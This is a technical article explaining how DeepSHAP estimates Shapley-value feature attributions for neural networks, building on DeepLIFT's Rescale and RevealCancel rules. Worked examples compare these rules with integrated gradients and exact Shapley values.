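# DeepSHAP: estimating Shapley values for deep networks by backpropagation

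## Shapley values as explanations, and what they cost to compute

DeepSHAP explains single predictions of deep neural networks. It takes one input to a network, such as an image or a patient's record, which is called the explained input. It gives each feature of that input (a pixel, a blood pressure reading) a number, called an attribution, that represents the feature's share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced DeepSHAP as one of several ways to approximate Shapley values, a rule for dividing credit that Lloyd Shapley developed for game theory in the early 1950s. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most networks, so how good DeepSHAP is depends on how close its attributions come to them.

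Dividing a prediction among features is easy when the model is linear. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, then moving feature $i$ from a comparison value $b_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ changes the output by $\beta_i (x_i - b_i)$, whatever values the other features have, and these changes sum to the total change in output. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others. Lundberg and Lee illustrate this problem with a toy model of a sickness score, which is 5 when a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both, adding the fever first raises the score by 5, but adding it after the cough lowers the score by 3. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value averages over both. This gives the fever 1 and, by symmetry, the cough 1, and the two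 attributions sum to the score of 2.

### The formula and its properties

Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ are available. The function $v$ is the value function. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the subset $S$. The fraction in front looks arbitrary but is only a count of orders. There are $n!$ orders in which to add the features one at a time. For feature $i$ to arrive when exactly the members of $S$ are already there, those members must come first, in any of $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ features must come afterwards, in any of $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. So the weight is the share of all orders in which $i$ meets precisely $S$,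 and the formula is the same as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$. With three features, the empty subset and the subset of both other features each have weight 1/3, while the two single-feature subsets have 1/6 each. Every subset size carries the same total weight.

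Lundberg and Lee base their case for Shapley values on a uniqueness theorem. They consider additive explanations, which have the form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent. They require these explanations to satisfy three properties.

Efficiency, also called local accuracy, requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the prediction and $\phi_0$, the output with every feature absent. Shapley values meet this condition because the successive changes within any one order sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

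Missingness requires a feature that is missing from the explained input itself, such as a word that does not occur in a text, to have zero attribution. The condition has no effect when every feature has a value.

Consistency compares attributions in two models. If adding feature $i$ to each subset of the other features changes the first model's output by at least as much as the second's, then the feature's attribution must be at least as large in the first model.

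Lundberg and Lee built on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young to prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. They concluded that any additive method that produces different values must violate efficiency or consistency.

The theorem takes the value function as given, which limits what it supports. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey of 24 such algorithms, point out that Shapley values satisfy the axioms for any value function, and that an axiom about the value function is not the same as an axiom about the model. Two people can compute correct Shapley values for the same prediction and get different numbers if they define a feature's absence differently.

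### What "absent" means for a network

A neural network needs a value for every input feature, so leaving a feature out means choosing a value to replace it. Most of the literature uses one of three methods to choose it. We write $(x_S; b_{\bar S})$ for a hybrid input that takes the features in $S$ from the explained input $x$ and all the others from another input $b$.

The simplest choice is a single baseline, one reference input whose values stand in for the absent features, for example an all-black image:

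$$v_{b}(S) = f(x_S; b_{\bar S}).$$

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley. They are exact and simple to define, but they depend heavily on the baseline, and a neutral baseline may not exist. Chen and colleagues note that a pixel that matches the baseline can get zero credit, however much it matters to the picture.

The marginal value function replaces the single baseline with a set $B$ of them, the background data, and averages the output over the set:

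$$v_{m}(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S; b_{\bar S}).$$

The background data are usually a sample of training examples. The marginal value function ignores the values of the features in $S$ when it fills in the absent features, so some of the hybrids may be implausible, such as a male patient with a recorded pregnancy. Many papers call the resulting attributions "interventional".

The conditional value function avoids such hybrids by drawing the absent features from their distribution given the available ones:

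$$v_{c}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with this conditional expectation. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal expectation, assuming that features are independent. The two are equal when that assumption holds. Otherwise, the conditional version requires estimating a separate distribution for every subset of features, and data sets rarely have enough matching rows. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps one person in the data has. Researchers still dispute which version gives better explanations, but DeepSHAP estimates the marginal one.

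The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, and $v_m$ is an average of single-baseline value functions, so the marginal Shapley value is the average of the single-baseline Shapley values over the background data. An algorithm such as DeepSHAP can therefore handle one baseline at a time and average at the end. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) includes a proof that the marginal Shapley value is this average.

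### A worked example

Consider the smallest network that shows the difficulty, a single unit with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in deep networks, returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input to be explained is $(2, 1)$, where the output is 2, and the baselines are two background points, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Each baseline requires four evaluations, one for each subset of the two features.

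| Features taken from (2, 1) | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Output, baseline (1, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | f(2, 0) = 1 | f(2, 1) = 2 | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ only | f(0, 1) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 1 | 0.5 |
| both | f(2, 1) = 2 | f(2, 1) = 2 | 2 |

For the baseline $(0,0)$, adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding $x_2$ then raises it to 2. If $x_2$ comes first, the output stays at 0 because the sum only reaches the ReLU's threshold, and $x_1$ then raises the output by 2. Averaging over the two orders gives the attributions $\phi_1 = (1+2)/2 = 1.5$ and $\phi_2 = (1+0)/2 = 0.5$.

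With the baseline $(1,1)$, the second feature has the same value in the baseline and the explained input, so switching it never changes the output. The attributions are $(1, 0)$.

The marginal Shapley values are the average of the two results, $(1.25, 0.25)$. Computing them directly from the last column of the table gives the same numbers. They sum to 1.5, which is the prediction of 2 minus the mean background output of 0.5, as efficiency requires.

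Averaging the background points first and using the single baseline $(0.5, 0.5)$ saves work and is valid for linear models. Here it gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, which sums to 2 and is wrong for the marginal value function, because one background point lies below the ReLU's threshold and the other above it, a difference that the average doesn't preserve. The conditional value function can't be estimated directly from the same data, because no background point has $x_1 = 2$. One would first have to fit a model of the data to estimate the expectation given $x_1 = 2$.

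### Why exact computation fails

A set of $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets, so 20 features have about a million, and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set have about $10^{236}$. The marginal value function multiplies the number of network evaluations by the number of background points. On the hardware used in *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), plain enumeration was feasible only up to around 20 features.

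Some models have shortcuts for computing Shapley values. Linear models have a closed formula, and for decision trees an algorithm called Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact marginal values in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of baselines. For neural networks, complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no comparable shortcut works in general.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units, even when all features are independent. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which are at least as hard as the NP problems of deciding whether a solution exists. The proof uses the efficiency property, which says that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the model's average output. Anyone who could compute the attributions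 quickly could therefore subtract their sum from the prediction to get the average output over the whole input distribution. The paper shows that computing this average is #P-hard even for a single sigmoid unit with uniformly distributed inputs, by a reduction from counting the solutions of a number-partitioning puzzle.

This argument does not quite apply to DeepSHAP's setting, where the background is a finite list of points and computing the average output takes one pass through the list. Van den Broeck and colleagues also have a hardness result for finite data sets, but it concerns conditional values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a single baseline, no algorithm computes exact Shapley values of sigmoid networks in polynomial time unless P equals co-NP, which complexity theorists widely believe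 to be false. A single baseline is a background set of size one, so computing marginal values is at least as hard. The proof builds a network that imitates a weighted vote, in which members hold different numbers of votes and a motion passes at a quota. A feature's Shapley value then exceeds a threshold exactly when the corresponding member can ever change the outcome, and deciding whether a member is powerless is co-NP-complete. The paper proves a similar result for recurrent networks with ReLU units.

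These are all worst-case results, so, as Boetius and colleagues remark, the values for a particular network may still be easy to compute. But this isn't guaranteed, and in practice people estimate them.

### Estimating by sampling

Permutation sampling follows the second version of the formula and replaces the average over all orders with an average over a few random ones. The idea is old: *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) traces sampling approximations back to Mann and Shapley in 1960, and *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits the general permutation algorithm to Castro and colleagues in 2009. For a network, one draws a random order and a baseline, starts from the baseline, and switches the features to their explained values one by one in that order. The network evaluates the hybrid after each switch, and the change in output counts as one sample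 of that feature's contribution. The estimates are correct on average and always satisfy efficiency, but each order costs about $n$ network evaluations and yields only one sample per feature. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) contains a bound on the number of orders that guarantees a given accuracy. The paper deals with the value of training examples, but the mathematics is the same for features. If the output ranges over an interval of length $r$, then

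$$T \ge \frac{2r^2 n}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders keep the error of the whole attribution vector (its Euclidean length) below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 784 pixels, an output between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 1.6 million orders and more than a billion network evaluations. The bound covers the worst case, and fewer orders may well do. It does show how the number of inputs enters twice, once in the number of orders and once in the cost of each.

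KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside DeepSHAP, turns the problem into a regression. One samples subsets of features, evaluates the network on the corresponding hybrids, and fits the additive model $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the outputs by weighted least squares. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes all subsets and each has the weight

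$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset, so $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\emptyset)$ and the attributions must sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In the worked example with baseline $(0,0)$, the two remaining subsets have equal weight, so the regression minimises $(1-\phi_1)^2 + (0-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$. The solution is $(1.5, 0.5)$, as before. KernelSHAP is model-agnostic, since it queries the model without using its internal structure. By default it fills in absent features with the marginal value function, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, so it estimates the same Shapley values as DeepSHAP. Every sampled subset helps estimate all the attributions at once, and in Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than earlier sampling methods for similar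 accuracy.

KernelSHAP remains noisy when the sample is small. In the experiments of *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), nearly all the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias, and the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples. Halving the typical error thus takes about four times as many queries. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing each sampled subset with its complement helps. Chen and colleagues compared the main sampling methods on tree models, where exact values are available. Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features, but with 280 features it fell behind methods that take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most.

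The computation adds up quickly on large models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect language models, sampling 200 of the $2^{100}$ possible subsets for each of 285 questions. This took 57,000 calls per model, and the paper claims enough precision only for the adjectives with large effects. A single KernelSHAP run also gives no estimate of its own error. To measure the spread, Boetius and colleagues repeated KernelSHAP 100 times on three networks for tabular data, using the largest sample sizes that fit into memory. The repetitions took between 123 and 351 seconds, on networks small enough that exact values were available for comparison.

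Lundberg and Lee ran KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples in their MNIST experiment. Each sample requires at least one full pass through the network, and the regression discards the network's intermediate computations. Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP because these computations are useful. A deep network is a composition of simple operations whose individual Shapley values are easy to compute, and an existing method, DeepLIFT, could already pass contributions backward from each operation to the one before it.

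## DeepLIFT: passing a change in output back through the layers

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT to fix a problem with explanations that rely on gradients. The gradient of a network's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train most networks, computes the gradients for all features in a single pass from the output back to the input. Attributions based on gradients therefore take little compute, and they usually multiply each gradient by the feature's value (the gradient × input method). But a gradient only describes how the network behaves very close to the input being explained, where the output may be flat.

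### Where gradients go wrong

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the fault with a small network that computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At the input $(1,1)$, the ReLU's argument is $-1$. The ReLU is saturated there, meaning that its curve is flat, so a small change in either feature has no effect. Both gradients are zero, so gradient × input assigns zero to both features, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. Setting one feature at a time to 0 doesn't reveal their effect either, because the other feature alone keeps the output at 1.

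Gradients can also overstate a feature's contribution. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ has gradient 0 when $x$ is below 10 and gradient 1 when $x$ is above it. When $x$ rises just past 10, the output is still close to 0, but gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10. The difference of $-10$ comes from the bias, the constant inside the unit, which gradient × input leaves out because it is not a feature.

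### Reference activations and multipliers

DeepLIFT avoids both problems by comparing two runs of the network, one on the explained input and one on a baseline. Each unit $t$ has some activation $t^0$ in the baseline run, its reference activation, and the difference from reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. Take any units $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that together determine $t$. DeepLIFT assigns each of them a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ such that

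$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this condition summation-to-delta. It is the efficiency property applied to units inside the network as well as to its inputs. If the $x_i$ are the input features and $t$ is the network's output, their contributions are their attributions.

To pass contributions through many layers, DeepLIFT works with multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that caused it:

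$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a partial derivative, except that the change is the whole step from baseline to explained input. Multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives. If the $x_i$ feed a layer of units $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then DeepLIFT defines

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}.$$

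This chain rule for multipliers lets the algorithm start at the output and work backwards one layer at a time, just as backpropagation does.

The chain rule also preserves efficiency. Suppose that the contributions of the $x_i$ to each single unit $y_j$ sum to $\Delta y_j$, and that the contributions of the $y_j$ to the output sum to $\Delta z$. Then

$$\sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z} \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z.$$

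The inner sum equals $\Delta y_j$, which leaves the same sum one layer closer to the output. Repeating this step through the layers shows that the contributions total $\Delta z$ at every layer, including the input. If a connection skips a layer, the sum must also include the units where that connection starts. The argument requires only that each operation have a rule that satisfies efficiency locally, so it guarantees the total but not that the total is divided well among the features.

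### The rules for single operations

The linear rule applies to fully connected and convolutional layers. If $z = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, so the contribution of $x_i$ is $w_i \Delta x_i$ and its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. The bias $c$ is the same in both runs, so it cancels in $\Delta z$ and receives no contribution.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of a single input, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. For $h = g(z)$, efficiency leaves no choice, because the only input must receive the whole change:

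$$m_{\Delta z \Delta h} = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z}.$$

Together with the linear rule, this gives $x_i$ the contribution $w_i \Delta x_i \cdot \Delta h / \Delta z$. Each input's share of $\Delta h$ is proportional to its weighted change, $w_i \Delta x_i$.

The quotient becomes numerically unstable when $\Delta z$ is close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient in that case, because the quotient approaches the derivative $g'(z^0)$ as $\Delta z$ shrinks. The threshold for switching to the gradient is a software setting. Captum's *deep lift* documentation gives a default of $10^{-10}$ for its PyTorch implementation.

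In the saturated network above, with baseline $(0,0)$, the argument of the ReLU falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is $1/2$, whereas its gradient was 0. Each feature has weight $-1$ going into the ReLU, and the ReLU has weight $-1$ going into the output, so each feature's multiplier is $(-1)(1/2)(-1) = 1/2$. The attributions are $1/2$ each and sum to 1, the change in the network's output. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ with baseline 0, an input just above the threshold, at $10+\epsilon$, gets an attribution of $\epsilon$, which equals the change in output.

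The RevealCancel rule deals with inputs that push a unit in opposite directions. It splits $\Delta z$ into $\Delta z^+$, the sum of all positive terms $w_i \Delta x_i$, and $\Delta z^-$, the sum of all negative ones. The positive group then receives its average effect on $h$ over two cases, one where it acts alone and one where the negative group has already acted:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta z^+) - g(z^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0+\Delta z^- +\Delta z^+) - g(z^0+\Delta z^-)\bigr].$$

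The formula for $\Delta h^-$ is the same with the signs swapped. $\Delta h^+$ and $\Delta h^-$ are the Shapley values of the two groups, so $\Delta h^+ + \Delta h^- = \Delta h$. Each group has its own multiplier, $\Delta h^+/\Delta z^+$ or $\Delta h^-/\Delta z^-$, and each member of a group receives a share of the group's credit in proportion to its weighted change.

In deeper layers, the rule must track the positive and negative parts of each unit's change separately. A unit can have $\Delta x_i = 0$ because a positive part of 2 and a negative part of $-2$ cancel. Then $w_i \Delta x_i$ has no sign to determine which group the unit belongs to, and a multiplier of zero would lose both parts. The linear rule therefore uses half the weight for each group.

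### The minimum of two inputs

The two rules give different answers for a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

When the input changes from the baseline $(0,0)$ to the explained input $(3,2)$, the network's output goes from 0 to 2. The ReLU's argument $z = x_1 - x_2$ and its output $h$ both go from 0 to 1.

Under the Rescale rule, the ReLU has multiplier $1/1 = 1$. The first feature contributes 3 to the output directly and $-3$ through the ReLU, so its attribution is 0. The second feature acts only through the ReLU. It contributes $-2$ to $h$ and therefore $+2$ to the output, so the attributions are $(0, 2)$.

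Under RevealCancel, $\Delta z^+ = 3$ comes from the first feature and $\Delta z^- = -2$ from the second. The formulas give

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12(3-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 2, \qquad \Delta h^- = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-3) = -1.$$

The first feature now contributes 3 directly and $-2$ through the ReLU, which leaves 1. The second contributes $-(-1) = 1$. RevealCancel gives $(1,1)$.

This is also the exact Shapley answer. With either feature at its baseline value of 0, the minimum is 0, so whichever feature is added second raises the output by 2, and averaging over the two orders gives 1 each. Rescale gets a different answer because it treats the second feature's effect on the ReLU as a fixed $-2$, but that effect is zero when $x_1$ is 0, since the ReLU is then off with or without $x_2$. Rescale's attributions are also unstable near a tie. If $x_1$ drops from just above 2 to just below it,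 almost all the credit moves from the second feature to the first.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the same function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either $(0,2)$ or $(1,1)$. Their own method also gives all the credit to the smaller input, which determines the output. For a method that aims at Shapley values, though, the correct answer is $(1,1)$.

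A drawback of RevealCancel is that it can assign nonzero contributions to the inputs of a unit that stays off. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 0 at both the input $(3,4)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. Rescale assigns 0 to both features, while RevealCancel assigns $1.5$ and $-1.5$. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that Rescale may be preferable when activity below a unit's threshold is only noise. But $1.5$ and $-1.5$ are the exact Shapley values in this case, so Rescale's result is cleaner but less accurate as an estimate of them.

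Their experiment on simulated DNA shows both effects. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. They then trained a network on three tasks, including detecting whether a sequence contained both motifs. This task resembles the minimum because neither motif is enough without the other. Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less, as did gradient × input, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Using RevealCancel in the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier, so combining the two rules worked best. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Neither experiment compared the scores with exact Shapley values, so it is unclear how much of the noise was error.

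### Which output to explain

Efficiency can also make attributions misleading when the output is a probability. Suppose a sigmoid turns the sum $x_1 + x_2$ into a probability, and the baseline is $(0,0)$, where the probability is 0.5. For the input $(50, 0)$, the probability is almost 1 and the first feature gets an attribution of 0.5. For $(100, 100)$, the probability is still almost 1, but each feature gets 0.25. The first feature's attribution halves even though its value doubles, because the attributions of both features must now add up to a change that can't exceed 0.5.

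Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the score that enters the final sigmoid or softmax. Softmax turns the scores of several classes into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises all scores equally should get no credit, so with softmax Shrikumar and colleagues also subtract each feature's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class.

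### Rescale as an average gradient

The Rescale rule has a close connection to the gradients it replaces. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that DeepLIFT with this rule is ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. Wherever the chain rule would use the derivative $g'(z)$ of a nonlinear function, DeepLIFT uses

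$$\frac{g(z) - g(z^0)}{z - z^0} = \int_0^1 g'\bigl(z^0 + \alpha(z - z^0)\bigr)\, d\alpha,$$

which is the average slope of the function between the baseline run and the explained run. At the end, each feature's result is multiplied by $x_i - b_i$, its distance from the baseline. This makes DeepLIFT easy to implement, because software that already computes gradients only needs a different backward step for its nonlinear functions. Captum does exactly this for one-input operations in PyTorch.

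Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also replaces the gradient with an average, but takes it over the whole network. It moves the input along a straight line from the baseline $b$ to $x$ and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

These attributions also satisfy efficiency. Computing the integral requires evaluating the gradient at many points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. DeepLIFT needs only one forward pass for the baseline, one for the explained input and one backward pass.

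*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale and integrated gradients agree for a single layer. When the inputs of a unit move along a straight line, their weighted sum $z$ changes at a constant rate from $z^0$ to its final value, so the average slope along the line is the slope Rescale uses. In a deeper network, the two methods generally give different results. Units in later layers switch on and off at different points along the line, and integrated gradients averages the product of all their slopes, while Rescale averages each slope separately and then multiplies the averages.

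A pair of networks from Sundararajan and colleagues makes the difference visible:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks have the same output for every input, because the arguments of their outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1 < 1$, and then both outer ReLUs return 0. At the input $(3,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the output is 1. In network $A$, the argument of the outer ReLU rises by 2 and its output by 1, so Rescale halves the incoming contributions of 3 and $-1$ to get $(1.5, -0.5)$. In network $B$, the inner ReLU reduces the first feature's contribution to 2, and the outer ReLU leaves the contributions unchanged, which gives $(2, -1)$.

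The table compares these results with those for the minimum and for the single ReLU unit from the earlier example, all with baseline $(0,0)$.

| Method | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (3, 2) | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at (2, 1) | Network A at (3, 1) | Network B at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | (0, 2) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| RevealCancel | (1, 1) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
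| Integrated gradients | (0, 2) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Exact Shapley values | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

RevealCancel does well on these examples, but it doesn't always improve on Rescale. In the second column, both features push the ReLU's input up, so the negative group is empty and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale.

Sundararajan and colleagues use networks $A$ and $B$ to show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with identical outputs receive identical attributions. They consider this a serious defect because training can produce different weights for the same function. Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on the function, so they satisfy the requirement. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists Rescale as implementation invariant, but the last two columns of the table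 show that it is not.

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on classifiers for digits, photographs and film reviews, and found a very high correlation between Rescale and integrated gradients, especially for simple networks. They concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good and faster approximation. The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. Their version of DeepLIFT has no special rule for a product and uses its ordinary gradient. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(3,2)$ with a zero baseline, this gives each feature an attribution of 4, so the attributions sum to 8 although the output changes by only 4. The telescoping argument fails because the product's local contributions don't sum to its change. Shrikumar and colleagues had left open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks and how to treat operations that take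 the maximum of several units.

Shrikumar and colleagues also left the choice of baseline open. They advise asking what difference one wants to measure and relying on domain knowledge. For handwritten digits, they used an all-zero image, since zero is the background. For DNA, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters. They also got sensible results for DNA by shuffling each sequence several times, using each shuffled copy as a baseline and averaging the attributions, much as DeepSHAP does with its background data. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps the Rescale rule and changes only the baseline, from a vector of zeros to an observed record.

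## How DeepSHAP computes its attributions

A year before the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, noticed that DeepLIFT's attributions are the exact Shapley values of a linearized version of the network, in which a straight line with a suitable slope replaces each nonlinear function. Shapley values of linear functions are easy to compute once the slopes are chosen. Shrikumar and colleagues had set the slopes by rules that Lundberg and Lee called "intuitive, but arbitrary". Lundberg and Lee proposed to derive them instead from the Shapley values of each network component, such as a single activation function, because each component is simple enough to solve exactly.

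The note doesn't include an algorithm. The 2017 SHAP paper turned the idea into Deep SHAP, a rule for combining components.

### The composition rule

Lundberg and Lee state the rule for a network of three functions. The input features are $y_1$ and $y_2$. They feed two hidden functions, whose outputs $x_1 = f_1(y)$ and $x_2 = f_2(y)$ feed a final function $f_3$. The printed equations mix up some indices. The first has $i$ in one place where it needs $j$, and the last treats $f_3$ as a function of $y$, although its inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $F(y) = f_3(f_1(y), f_2(y))$ for the whole network, the corrected equations are

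$$m_{x_j f_3} = \frac{\phi_j(f_3, x)}{x_j - E[x_j]}, \qquad m_{y_i f_j} = \frac{\phi_i(f_j, y)}{y_i - E[y_i]},$$

$$m_{y_i F} = \sum_{j=1}^{2} m_{y_i f_j}\, m_{x_j f_3}, \qquad \phi_i(F, y) \approx m_{y_i F}\,(y_i - E[y_i]).$$

The first equation gives each input of the final function a multiplier in DeepLIFT's sense. This multiplier is the input's exact Shapley value for that function alone, divided by the difference between the input and its expected value. The second equation does the same for the hidden functions. The third is DeepLIFT's chain rule, which combines the multipliers, and the fourth turns the combined multiplier back into an attribution.

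Only the fourth equation is an approximation, because the first three are definitions. The error comes from combining multipliers computed for each function separately. The Shapley values of $f_3$ are based on orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ each switch from their reference value to their actual value in one step. But when the features $y_1$ and $y_2$ switch one at a time, the first switch can move both $x_1$ and $x_2$ part of the way. The composition rule never evaluates $f_3$ at these intermediate points.

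The expected values in the denominators are ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee describe DeepLIFT's reference input as an estimate of $E[x]$, which suggests a single baseline equal to the mean input. A hidden unit's reference value is then its activation on that input. One could also take the equations literally, averaging each unit's activation over the background data and computing each component's Shapley values relative to the whole background.

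The literal reading preserves efficiency but can require dividing by zero. Suppose a ReLU receives $-1$ from one background point and $1$ from another, so its mean argument is 0 and its mean output is 0.5. If the explained input gives it an argument of 0, its output is 0 and the argument's Shapley value is $-0.5$. The multiplier would then be $-0.5$ divided by zero. With a single baseline, a nonzero value is never divided by zero, because an input that equals its baseline value has no effect on the component and so has a Shapley value of zero. The only remaining case is $0/0$, which is harmless and can be settled by convention.

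### Components with exact solutions

Lundberg and Lee list three kinds of component whose Shapley values are quick to compute: linear functions, activation functions with one input, and max pooling, which passes on the largest of several units. DeepLIFT's linear rule gives the exact values for the first kind, and its Rescale rule gives them for the second. So in a network with only linear layers and ReLUs, the 2017 composition rule gives the same results as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a mean baseline.

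What it adds is a rule for the maximum, which Shrikumar and colleagues had left open. Suppose that a maximum has $m$ inputs, all with baseline value 0, and sort their actual values so that $0 \le v_1 \le \dots \le v_m$. When the inputs arrive in random order, input $i$ raises the maximum only if everything before it was smaller. It then raises the maximum by its distance from the largest of its predecessors. Input $j$ is that largest predecessor exactly when, among the $m-j+1$ inputs from $v_j$ upwards, $j$ arrives first and $i$ second. This has probability $1/((m-j+1)(m-j))$. Input $i$ arrives before all others with probability $1/m$, so

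$$\phi_i = \frac{v_i}{m} + \sum_{j<i} \frac{v_i - v_j}{(m-j)(m-j+1)}.$$

The sum has one term for each pair of inputs, so the work grows with $m^2$ rather than $2^m$. Lundberg and Lee likewise describe their algorithm as finding the probability that each input raises the maximum above every other input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) cites their result for max-pooling layers with the same quadratic complexity.

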